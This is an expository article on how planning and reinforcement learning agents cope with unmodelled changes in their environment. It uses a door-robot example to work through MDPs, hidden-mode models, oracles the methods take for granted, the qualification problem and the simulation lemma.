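# Planning and Reinforcement Learning When the World Changes Outside the Model

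## What it means for the world to change outside the model

Automated planning and reinforcement learning are the two main approaches in artificial intelligence to choosing actions in sequence, where each action affects the situation in which the next is chosen. The system that chooses is called an agent, whether it is a robot, a lift controller or a program that operates a computer. A planner works out what to do from a description of each action's effects. A reinforcement learning agent starts without such a description and improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

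Planning and reinforcement learning both depend on regularities of the form "in this situation, this action usually leads to that situation". These regularities can stop holding for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, somebody locks a door, a motor wears out, or an administrator makes a file server read-only. Events that the agent's actions do not cause are called exogenous events. Many are harmless because a designer foresaw them and gave them a probability. The difficult ones change the results of actions in ways the agent's predictions don't cover.

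### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory starts from one mathematical object, the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ from state $s$ under action $a$;
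- a reward function $R$, which attaches a number to each transition;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward $k$ steps away to $\gamma^k$ of its face value.

"Markov" refers to the condition that the current state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state (or a probability to every action). The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the policy collects from there on average, $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k} \mid s_t=s\right]$. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

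$$V^*(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big],$$

and the best policy picks the maximising action in each state.

For example, a robot has to reach a desk on the far side of a door. It walks 3 steps to the door and tries it until it opens. Each try takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the successful try carries the robot through. It then walks 2 more steps to the desk. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the desk. Opening the door takes $1/0.9 = 1.11$ tries on average, so the expected length of the trip is $5 + 1/0.9 = 6.11$ steps. A detour takes 12 steps from the start, or 15 from the door, since the robot must first walk back. From the start, the door route is almost six steps shorter on average. From the door, it takes 3.11 steps on average, compared with 15 for the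 detour.

A planner that has $P$ and $R$ can solve the Bellman equation directly by dynamic programming. A learner that lacks them has two options, described by Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999) in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. Model-based learning first acquires a model of the environment and derives a policy from it, while model-free learning finds a policy directly through interaction. The "model" here is the agent's own version of the transition function, which may differ from the true one. With a model, an agent needs much less real experience. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton (1990) had a program find its way through a 6-by-9 maze and, between real moves, practice imaginary ones in the model it had learned so far. With 100 imaginary moves per real move, the program had usually found the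 shortest path by its fourth trip. By trial and error alone, it learned only about one more step of the route on each early trip.

Model-free agents have this problem too, even though they have no model to go wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), dynamic programming and model-free learning both assume that the transition function and reward do not change over time. The door's 0.9 is still part of a model-free agent's learned value of −3.11 for trying the door, where it is harder to find and correct.

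An environment that meets this assumption is called stationary. In reinforcement learning, this means that the environment itself stays fixed, so a given policy has the same expected performance whenever it is run. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) distinguishes this from the statistical sense of the word, which describes a series of data whose distribution stays the same over time.

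### Chance, hidden variables and unmodelled changes

One day a caretaker locks the door. The true probability that a try succeeds is now 0, but in the robot's model it is still 0.9. The robot's policy is to try the door whenever it is in the state "at the door". A failed try leaves it in that state, so it tries again, forever. The state doesn't record past failures, and under the Markov condition it already contains everything relevant to the future. Even after a hundred failures, the expected number of steps to the desk under the model is still 3.11.

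People use "uncertainty" for at least three kinds of ignorance, and this discussion covers only one of them.

An unlikely outcome does not by itself make the model wrong. The model already includes the door's one-in-ten failure rate, and the policy is optimal for that rate. Even when the door is normal, three failures in a row will happen about once in a thousand visits.

A hidden variable makes planning harder, but the theory still covers it. Suppose the designer had thought of locks and had given the model two versions of the door, an unlocked one that opens with probability 0.9 and a locked one that never opens, with a 1% chance that the door is locked on any given day. The robot cannot see the lock, but it can apply Bayes' rule to its failures. The probability that the door is locked rises to 9% after one failed try, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. Another try takes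 one step and saves 13 if it succeeds (2 steps remain, where the detour would have taken 15), so it is worth making if the chance of success exceeds 1 in 13. After three failures that chance is 8.1%, just high enough to justify a fourth try. After the fourth failure the robot turns round, and it reaches the desk after 22 steps in all.

The general form of such a model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only indirect evidence of the state and keeps a probability distribution over what the state might be. Choi and colleagues proposed a special case for changing environments, the hidden-mode MDP. The environment is always in one of a few modes, each an ordinary MDP with its own transition function. The agent observes the state but not the mode, which switches at random with fixed probabilities, whatever the agent does. Their example is a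 lift in an office building with morning-rush, evening-rush and quiet modes, where an emergency meeting on one floor can change the traffic pattern regardless of what the lift does. For $M$ modes, $N$ states and $K$ actions, the restriction to modes reduces the number of parameters from $M^2N^2K$ in the equivalent POMDP to $N^2MK+M^2$. Choi and colleagues tested their learning algorithm on a small traffic-light problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, for which the hidden-mode model has 393 parameters and the POMDP has 1,152. The algorithm needed less data and less computing time than its POMDP counterpart.

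The hidden-mode model does need the number of modes, which the paper takes as known. The third case is an unmodelled change, meaning a change in the transition function that no part of the agent's model represents or assigns a probability. A robot whose model has no lock is in this position, and Bayes' rule cannot help it, because a possibility with probability zero keeps probability zero however many failures follow. A robot that models two versions of the door can also face an unmodelled change, for example if builders close the detour, because its modes cover only the door.

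"Unmodelled" describes a relation between a world and a model, so the same locked door can be modelled in one model and unmodelled in another. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* states formally that one can move any source of non-stationarity into the unobserved part of the state and obtain a stationary POMDP. In principle, better modelling might therefore eliminate unmodelled change, but this rewriting doesn't supply the list of hidden values and their probabilities, or enough data to learn them. The paper itself needs a further assumption about how a policy's performance evolves over the sequence before its problem becomes tractable.

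### Why putting the time into the state does not help

A seemingly neater approach is to include time in the state, which makes the process stationary by construction. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines a non-stationary MDP as one whose transition and reward functions carry a time index, $p_t(s'\mid s,a)$ and $r_t(s,a,s')$. If the state is the pair $(s,t)$ instead of $s$, "at the door on Monday" and "at the door on Tuesday" become different states with different transition probabilities, and a single transition function that never changes covers them all.

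Adding time to the state is the right approach for some problems. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) cites earlier work that replaced $s$ with $(t,s)$ in tasks with a fixed number of steps, which improved the performance of existing algorithms. The clock restarts with every episode in such tasks, so a state like "at the door, with four steps left" recurs. States also recur when a caretaker locks the door at six every evening, if the state includes the hour.

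In a single run through calendar time, the robot visits each pair of state and time at most once. After a thousand trips it has visited a thousand pairs once each and has no data on the pair it will meet tomorrow. Lecarpentier and Rachelson write that "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis". The enlarged process, whose states are these pairs, is stationary and has a best policy, which Chen and Allen write as a sequence of time-specific rules $(\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots)$, but the agent can't learn that policy before it needs it. Even if the agent knew today's transition function exactly, which is a strong assumption, it still wouldn't know tomorrow's.

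To learn anything about tomorrow from today, one has to assume that the two are related. On this the literature agrees to an unusual degree. Choi and colleagues call learning impossible where there is no regularity in the way the environment changes. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) sees little hope of a good future policy if the outside process is arbitrary, and therefore assumes changes smooth enough that no policy's performance ever jumps. Lecarpentier and Rachelson put a speed limit on the transition function,

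$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t'|,$$

where the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

When the caretaker locks the door, a probability of 0.9 moves back by one cell within one time step, so $L_p$ must be at least 0.9. With a limit that loose, any door like this one may shut at any moment, so we can predict hardly anything about the future. If the limit is tight enough to be informative, it rules out the door being locked. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for friction, or for the air currents around a glider (one of the examples that Lecarpentier and Rachelson give), but it makes the future more predictable by excluding the kind of event that strands the robot.

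### Drift, abrupt change and one-off interference

Unmodelled changes also differ in how they unfold, and a response that suits one can be the wrong response to another.

Drift is gradual. Suppose the hinge stiffens and the probability of opening falls by 0.01 a week. From the start, the door remains the better route until that probability drops below 1/7, which takes 76 weeks. The change doesn't happen on any particular day, and last month's data are only slightly wrong. The sensible response is to track the drift by continually updating the estimate, with more weight on recent tries.

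An abrupt change is sudden and lasting. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models it as a piecewise transition function, with $P_0$ applying until time $T_0$, then $P_1$ until $T_1$, and so on. Data from before the change can then distort estimates for a long time. Suppose a robot has opened the door in 900 of 1,000 tries and estimates the probability of success as the plain average of all tries. Once the door is locked, the robot at the door needs more than 10,700 failures before the average falls below 1/13 and the detour looks shorter. If each new try counts for a tenth of the estimate, 24 failures are enough. It would be better still to detect the change and discard all the old data.

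Sutton ran an experiment very close to this one. He put three learning programs in a maze, blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, then ran them for another 2,000 steps. All three kept learning, but averaged over 50 runs, one earned almost no further reward, while the other two found the longer path after about 800 steps. So continued learning does not guarantee recovery, and recovery can be slow even in a maze of 54 cells.

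In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that adapt through their recorded history while their parameters stay fixed. Their survey matches responses to temporal patterns in much the same way, with detection and forgetting for abrupt shifts, smoothing for drift, and long-term memory for conditions that return. Some experiments support treating drift separately. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) let the dynamics of simulated environments drift, for instance by varying the mass of a walking body or the chance that a slip replaces the chosen action. Methods that protect what a network has already learned did better than methods that reset part of the network to make room for new learning. Most earlier tests had used abrupt changes, which may call for more resetting.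 However, as Chua and colleagues note, the drifting quantity in these experiments may return to earlier values, so old knowledge can become useful again, whereas a motor that only wears out does not return to its earlier condition.

One-off interference is a single event after which the old transitions apply again. For example, a trolley blocks the door during one try, or a passer-by picks the robot up and puts it down two cells back. Run and Ding have no separate entry for this, and it is easy to mistake for a very short abrupt change. Unlike an abrupt change, it leaves the model as accurate as before, and only the robot's position may differ from what the model predicted. A policy handles this automatically because it assigns an action to every state, including the one where the robot has landed, whereas a fixed list of actions (three steps, open, two steps) does not adjust to the new position.

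Relearning can make things worse here. If the robot stops trying the door after finding it blocked once, every later trip takes 12 steps instead of 6.11, and the robot never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. Sutton found the same problem in a second maze, where he left the long path unchanged and opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the program with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found the shortcut, and that bonus had slightly lowered its rate of reward beforehand.

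After one failed try, the robot cannot tell whether the hinge is stiff, a trolley is in the way, or the door is locked. It may also be an ordinary failure, since a normal door fails one time in ten. Yet the robot should turn round if the door is locked, try again if a trolley is in the way, and slightly adjust its estimate of the door's failure rate if the hinge is stiff.

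## Listing what the agent takes for granted, including its oracles

The robot's model contains no locks, trolleys or stiffening hinges. The designer could have included all three, but would first have had to notice that the model depends on their absence. Most such dependencies lie in what a model leaves out. To find them, a designer can go through the agent's actions one at a time and write down what must be true of the world for each action to work.

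### Assumptions, action by action

Planning textbooks state the broadest assumptions explicitly. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, describes classical planning, the simplest kind, as planning for a finite, static world with one actor, no concurrent actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty. The planning chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* also rules out exogenous events that change the state. A building with a caretaker violates nearly all of these assumptions.

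A classical planner describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Two conventions keep these descriptions short. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the state description counts as false, so the planner treats a door as unlocked unless it is described as locked. The second convention is that an action changes only what its effects mention. This assumes both that the robot doesn't lock the door by walking towards it and that nobody else locks it in the meantime. The first assumption is nearly always true, but the second is much riskier. The list of assumptions therefore needs separate entries for what an action leaves unchanged, who else could change it, and how fast.

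For the door robot, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Stays unchanged | Who else can change the state | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk one step | The next cell is free; the motors work | The robot moves one cell | Door, lock, detour | People with trolleys; wear on the motors | Trolleys within one step; wear over months |
| Try the door | The robot is at the door; the door is unlocked and clear | The robot passes through with probability 0.9, otherwise stays put | Lock, hinge | The caretaker; people with trolleys; wear on the hinge | Lock and trolleys within one step; hinge by 0.01 a week |
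| Take the detour | The whole corridor is open | The robot reaches the desk after 12 steps from the start | Corridor, door | Builders | Overnight, then for weeks |

The robot's original model contains only the positions, the step counts and the 0.9. For every other entry, the designer can assign a probability to its failure, add a sensor that checks it, or knowingly accept the risk. The column listing other actors is probably the most useful, because only a few people can lock the door and the designer can ask them. The caretaker, for example, might mention evening locking, fire drills and the week when the floors are polished.

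Speed matters because observations go out of date. Suppose somebody has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning the lock in each step. If the robot last saw the door $k$ steps ago, the chance that the lock has been turned since then is $1-0.999^k$. That is 0.3% over the three-step walk to the door, but 63% if the robot last saw the door 1,000 steps ago. The robot can therefore reasonably assume that the lock stays unchanged during a trip, but not overnight.

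A reinforcement learning agent has no written preconditions, so the designer has to reconstruct them from the training conditions. If the door was unlocked in every training run, an unlocked door is a precondition of the policy, even if nobody intended it. The policy itself can also provide evidence of what the agent takes for granted. *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) presents a way to use an agent's policy and goal to identify its world model, which is a learned model of what follows each action. A designer could then check the probability that this model assigns to the door opening.

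### Seven oracles

Other assumptions are about the method rather than the building. An oracle is a source of correct information that a method takes for granted. Oracles are easy to overlook in research because the experimenter usually wrote the simulator and knows exactly how it works and when it changes. After deployment, someone or something else has to supply that information.

| Oracle | What it supplies | What fails when it is false | Weaker assumption |
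|---|---|---|---|
| An exact simulator | The outcome of any action, without taking it | More search makes a wrong plan look more certain | A learned model that real outcomes keep correcting |
| A reset, or a return to an earlier state | A fresh start for every attempt | One irreversible step ends the search | Every state stays reachable from every other |
| A signal that a change has occurred | The moment when old data became obsolete | The agent keeps obsolete data or discards good data | Changes are far apart and occur where the agent goes |
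| A label for the current regime | Which of several known transition functions applies | The agent uses a policy for the wrong regime | A known number of regimes, which the agent tells apart by their outcomes |
| A known variation budget | The total amount of change to expect | The agent forgets too slowly or too quickly | A finite but unknown budget |
| The exact present transition function | Correct probabilities for today | Plans for tomorrow start from the wrong place | An estimate whose error margin grows with age |
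| A person who always answers | Facts that no model contains | The agent waits indefinitely | An answer before a deadline, or else a default action |

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, can search with an exact simulator because the rules of a game are known and fixed. The door robot can run its own model in the same way. With 10,000 simulated trips, it could estimate the average length of the door route, 6.11 steps, to within about 0.01. If the caretaker has locked the door, that estimate is useless however many trips the robot simulates. Sutton's maze programs learned a model instead of relying on an exact simulator, and corrected it after each real move.

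Search programs also depend on being able to return to an earlier state. A chess program can undo the moves it has imagined and try another branch. Episodes play a similar role in learning theory. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) divides the agent's experience into episodes of fixed length, each starting from a state drawn from an initial distribution, regardless of where the previous episode ended. For the robot, this would mean that somebody carries it back to its starting point after every trip. A robot whose door has latched behind it cannot count on that, and neither can a program that has overwritten half the files on a server just before the server becomes read-only.

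*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) lets the agent act in one unbroken run, without resets. It assumes that, under the transition function in force at any given moment, the agent could get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. The longest of these times is the diameter of the environment. A locked door doesn't violate the assumption, because the robot can still get from the door to the desk in 15 steps. If builders have also closed the detour, the diameter is infinite. The paper's performance bound grows in proportion to the largest diameter during the run, so it would also be infinite and would guarantee nothing about the robot's performance.

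A robot that averages over 1,000 old tries could discard them at once if it had a reliable signal that something had changed. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) replaces that signal with statistical tests. The program runs a learner built for stationary environments and restarts it when a test indicates a change. A good learner rarely takes actions that look poor, so it would miss changes in their effects. The program therefore sets aside some episodes for random actions and uses the results only for testing. The guarantee requires changes to be far enough apart and the agent to have some chance of reaching the places where they occur.

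Doing without the signal is harder than published guarantees suggest. MASTER, an earlier method, also came with a proof that it needs no advance knowledge of the changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that its detector could not trigger before about $1.4\times10^{19}$ episodes, even in problems small enough to list every state in a table. At one episode a second, this is more than thirty times the age of the universe. They also report an error in the proof and believe it cannot be fixed.

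A regime label is more informative than a change signal. A lift controller with a stored policy for each traffic pattern can look up the right one if it knows the current pattern. The hidden-mode model of Choi and colleagues infers the pattern instead, which adds few parameters. In their traffic-light problem, only 9 of the 393 parameters describe the switches between modes. A missing or wrong label is the greater danger. Suppose the robot reads from the building's calendar whether the door is open or locked that day, and the building closes unexpectedly. The calendar still lists the door as open, so the robot follows its open-door policy and tries the door forever.

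A variation budget limits the total amount of change over a run of $T$ steps. For transitions, Cheung and colleagues define it as

$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1.$$

At each step, one finds the state and action whose probabilities change most, adds up the absolute changes, and then sums these totals over the whole run. Locking the door lowers the probability of success by 0.9 and raises that of failure by the same amount, so it uses 1.8 units. The stiffening hinge uses 0.02 a week, or 1.52 over the 76 weeks before the detour becomes preferable. The budget measures how much the probabilities change, which can be very different from how much trouble the changes cause. A caretaker who locks the door every evening and unlocks it every morning uses about 1,300 units a year, although a robot with a clock could predict every change.

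Methods differ in how much information they require about the variation in the environment. According to Cheung and colleagues, an algorithm that Ortner and colleagues published in 2019 requires the amount of variation in each stretch of time. Their own SWUCRL2-CW algorithm, which learns from a sliding window of recent data, requires only the total variation over the run. If the designer sets that total too low, the window will be too long and obsolete data will distort the estimates. BORL adjusts SWUCRL2-CW during the run and keeps the same theoretical guarantee without requiring the total.

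The tree search of Lecarpentier and Rachelson assumes that the agent knows the true current transition function at each decision, and it plans for the worst change that their speed limit permits. A real robot's knowledge of the door dates from its last visit. Suppose the robot opened the door in 90 of 100 tries, the last of them four weeks ago, and the stiffening hinge lowers the success rate by at most 0.01 a week. The current rate could be about 0.06 lower because of sampling error and another 0.04 lower because of ageing, so the robot should allow for a rate as low as 0.80. The door route would then take $5+1/0.8=6.25$ steps on average, still far fewer than the detour. This margin allows for the hinge stiffening but not for the door being locked.

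An agent that asks a person whenever its plan fails can learn facts that no model contains, such as why a door is locked. But the person may be unavailable for the same reason the agent needs help. If the caretaker locks the door at six and goes home, a robot that asks at five past six waits until morning. People may also answer late when many agents ask at once. If the robot instead asks after one failed try, waits at most five steps and then takes the detour, it arrives after $3+1+5+15=24$ steps even if nobody answers.

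### Whether the list can be complete

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible. However many conditions one adds, somebody can always think of another.

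McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, contrasts everyday life with scientific theory. An astronomy textbook can state at the outset that only a body's mass, position and velocity matter to its orbit, not its shape or chemistry. In everyday situations, people don't know in advance which facts are relevant, and they run into obstacles nobody anticipated. A planning model is closer to the astronomy textbook, because the closed-world assumption treats everything outside the model as irrelevant.

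McCarthy's proposed solution was nonmonotonic reasoning, which, unlike ordinary logic, lets new facts overturn a conclusion drawn from earlier ones. For example, a robot could use the rule "the door opens unless something about it is abnormal" and assume that nothing is abnormal unless the known facts require it. The robot can then rely on the door without a list of everything that might go wrong, and withdraw the conclusion when it learns of a lock. But the rule doesn't give a probability that something is abnormal, so the robot can't use it to decide how many times to try the door before giving up.

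The big world hypothesis of Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gives a different reason why the list will stay incomplete, which is that the agent is too small to hold it. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), which announces a talk by Javed, describes the hypothesis as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the optimal value function and policy. Some later versions omit the word "many". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, for example, describes the world as far more complex than any agent or simulator, so approximations need continual updating.

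*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that, to a small agent, a large world appears to be always changing. Suppose the caretaker follows a fixed but complicated rota, with exceptions for holidays and evening events. If the robot's state included the rota and the calendar, the door's behavior would be stationary. But its state contains only "at the door", so it finds that the door opens nine times in ten on most days and never on others. The robot experiences an abrupt change even though the rota has stayed the same.

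*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can compute inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. Such an agent is always smaller than its environment, not just in many cases, however much capacity it has. The paper also concludes that the agent does worse if it stops learning, but this depends on the goal it is given. That goal, called interactivity, favours behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from past experience, which practically demands continued learning. A robot that only has to reach a desk may do well with a fixed policy as long as the door behaves as expected.

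### The case for a broad prior

The opposing view is that a broad enough prior leaves nothing unmodelled. A prior is the probability an agent assigns to each possibility before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule could not raise the probability of the unmodelled lock because it started at zero, so on this view the agent should give every possibility a nonzero prior probability.

Listing the agent's assumptions is less hopeless than the qualification problem makes it seem, because McCarthy's endless list is a list of causes, and a planner mainly needs to know their effects. A lock, a swollen frame and a sofa behind the door can all keep it from opening. A single catch-all hypothesis, that for some reason the door will not open today, covers all of them and any number of other causes.

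The probability of the catch-all, $w$, doesn't have to be accurate either. A normal door fails one try in ten and a stuck door fails every time, so each failure multiplies the odds of a stuck door by ten, and after $n$ failures they are roughly $w\times10^n$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, the robot gives up after five failures and reaches the desk after 23 steps. If $w$ is one in a million, it gives up after eight and arrives after 26, so underestimating the danger by a factor of a thousand adds only three steps. When the door is normal, the precaution adds almost no steps on average, because a normal door fails five times in a row only once in 100,000 visits, and the needless detour then wastes about 12 steps.

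The theoretical extreme is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its prior covers every computable environment, including a building where a lock appears in the third year, so no computable change falls outside its model. But as Lewandowski and colleagues point out, AIXI is not computable. A more practical hope rests on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that as models grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared representation of reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the big world hypothesis. If the platonic hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a sufficiently rich simulator should work in the real world without further learning.

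The weakness of the broad prior is that each hypothesis still has to predict something. McCarthy observed that somebody has to fix the sample space, the set of possible outcomes, before a probabilistic theory can be applied, and that a robot with human-level intelligence would have to do this for itself. The catch-all for the door works because the designer already made "the door opens" an outcome in the model. It doesn't help if a wet floor beyond the door ruins the motors, because the designer didn't include that outcome.

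The number of possible combinations of failures is a further difficulty. A maze the size of Sutton's, with 54 cells and four moves, has 216 pairs of cell and move. If each pair can either work or fail, there are $2^{216}$, or about $10^{65}$, possible patterns of failure. The robot needs only 216 separate probabilities if it treats the failures as independent, but independence is another assumption to list. When a fire alarm closes every fire door in the building, such a robot will try the first door five times, then the second door five times, and so on, because its model treats one closed door as no evidence about the next.

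With a broad prior, the designer does most of the work before deployment, varying as much as possible in training and adding hidden causes and catch-alls, and can then leave the policy fixed. Under the big world hypothesis, the agent needs to keep learning after deployment, with a limited memory. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a small agent cannot store everything about the world, so the designer also has to decide what the agent should keep and discard. Still, lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) under which a learner of limited size falls short of the best unlimited agent by an amount that depends only on the learner's size and the complexity of the environment.

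The door robot can use some of each. Catch-alls for the door and the detour take little effort to add and deal with causes that nobody listed, so there is little reason to leave them out. The robot still needs further learning, because if it reaches the desk after 23 steps today, it will waste the same five tries tomorrow unless it remembers the locked door. Because of the qualification problem, the last row of the designer's table should cover failures that fit none of the other rows. The cause of such a failure is unknown, so the row has to specify what the robot does next. If the door stays shut and the detour is blocked too, the robot could stop where it is and report both failures.

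## Estimating the damage when a transition is wrong

A designer who has listed a robot's assumptions still has to decide which ones need a sensor or a catch-all. The decision depends on how much reward the agent would lose if an assumption failed. The standard tool for estimating this loss is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. They needed it for work on exploration, where an agent's model is inaccurate because it has seen too little data. The lemma applies equally when a model becomes inaccurate because the world has changed, such as when somebody locks a door.

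### The simulation lemma

Let $P$ be the world's transition function after a change, and let $\hat P$ be the agent's model, which still describes the world before the change. The rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and 1. For every state and action, $P$ and $\hat P$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another therefore produces an L1 distance of 0.02. The stiffening hinge changes the door's transition probabilities by this amount in a week.

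The lemma bounds the gap between $V$, the true value of a policy, and $\hat V$, its value according to the model. The derivation follows the proof reproduced in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). $P(s'\mid s)$ denotes the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step under the policy.

1. Write both values with the Bellman equation and subtract. The immediate rewards cancel, which leaves $V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)V(s')-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\hat V(s')\big]$.

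2. Add and subtract $\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)V(s')$ inside the brackets. This separates the error made in the present step from the errors made later:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s)\,V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big).$$

3. Bound the error of the present step. All values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Because the differences $P-\hat P$ add up to zero, subtracting the midpoint $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from every value leaves the sum unchanged. After the subtraction no value is further from zero than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, so the sum is at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$.

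4. Bound the later errors. Their sum is an average of $V-\hat V$ over next states, so it cannot exceed $D$, the largest gap at any state. Hence $D\le \gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, appears twice because a single wrong step can affect all the remaining reward and the model can be wrong at every step. An error in the reward function has a milder effect, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, because it changes the rewards the agent collects without changing which states it visits.

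With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is 99 out of a possible 100. The bound then rules out almost no value for the policy, even though the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. The recursion lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so after a hundred steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and the count still goes on. Lobel and Parr instead follow the share of probability on which world and model agree. At least $1-\varepsilon/2$ of that share survives each step, so at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ of it survives $t$ steps. If the rest earns the maximum in one case and nothing in the other, the gap is at most

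$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.02$ this comes to 0.83 out of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, and 49.7 out of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no better one is possible under the same assumptions. In one version, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a state that its model treats as permanent, but in the real world each step has a 1% chance of moving it to a state that gives no reward forever. The original lemma therefore overstates the damage at $\gamma=0.99$, but a 1% error can still destroy half the value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements now have to come from how a model is trained rather than from a sharper analysis of the same gap.

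### Why the same locked door ruins one policy and spares another

The lemma's bound treats the largest transition error anywhere as if it occurred at every step, which makes it too loose to be useful for a locked door. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the desk and 0 afterwards, with $\gamma=0.99$. The rewards span the same width as before, so the lemma still holds. Locking the door changes the transition probabilities by 1.8, which gives a bound of 8,910, even though values can differ by at most 100.

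A more useful form comes from going back to step 2 and substituting the equation into itself repeatedly, instead of taking the maximum. For a trip that begins in $s_0$, this gives an exact result:

$$V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\gamma\sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s)\,V(s'),\qquad d(s)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted number of visits the policy makes to state $s$ in the model. If $\varepsilon(s)$ is the size of the error at $s$, the gap is at most $\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\sum_s d(s)\,\varepsilon(s)$. A designer can compute $d(s)$ by running the policy in the model before anything goes wrong.

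Applied to three policies for the robot, with the door locked, the formulas give:

| Policy | Discounted visits to the door | Bound weighted by visits | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the door until it opens | 1.08 | 96 | 94 |
| Try it five times, then take the detour | 1.08 | 96 | 15 |
| Take the detour from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that takes the detour loses nothing, because its policy never uses the transition that changed. The two policies that start with the door have the same bound, but the robot that repeats a failed try forever loses six times as much as the one that turns round. The bound uses the worst case for what follows a failed try, whereas the exact formula uses $V(s')$, the value of the state where the robot ends up. So the damage depends on how often the policy relies on the transition, how much probability has moved, and how much worse the new outcome is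 than the expected one. The designer often has most control over the last of these.

A robot can also misjudge a policy's value without losing reward through a bad choice. As the hinge stiffens, the robot's prediction is wrong from the first week, but the door stays the better route for 76 weeks. During that time, the robot would behave the same way with a corrected model.

### How a wrong prediction becomes a large loss

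Repeating an action that no longer works produces the largest loss in the table, because the robot's state doesn't record its failures. A program whose state description omits error messages can get stuck in the same way, repeatedly trying to save to a read-only file server. Loops can also pass through several states. Suppose a robot learns that the door is locked but corrects only the value of standing at the door. It turns back, reaches a cell whose old value still assumes an unlocked door, and heads for the door again. It will go back and forth until it has corrected the values of enough cells in between.

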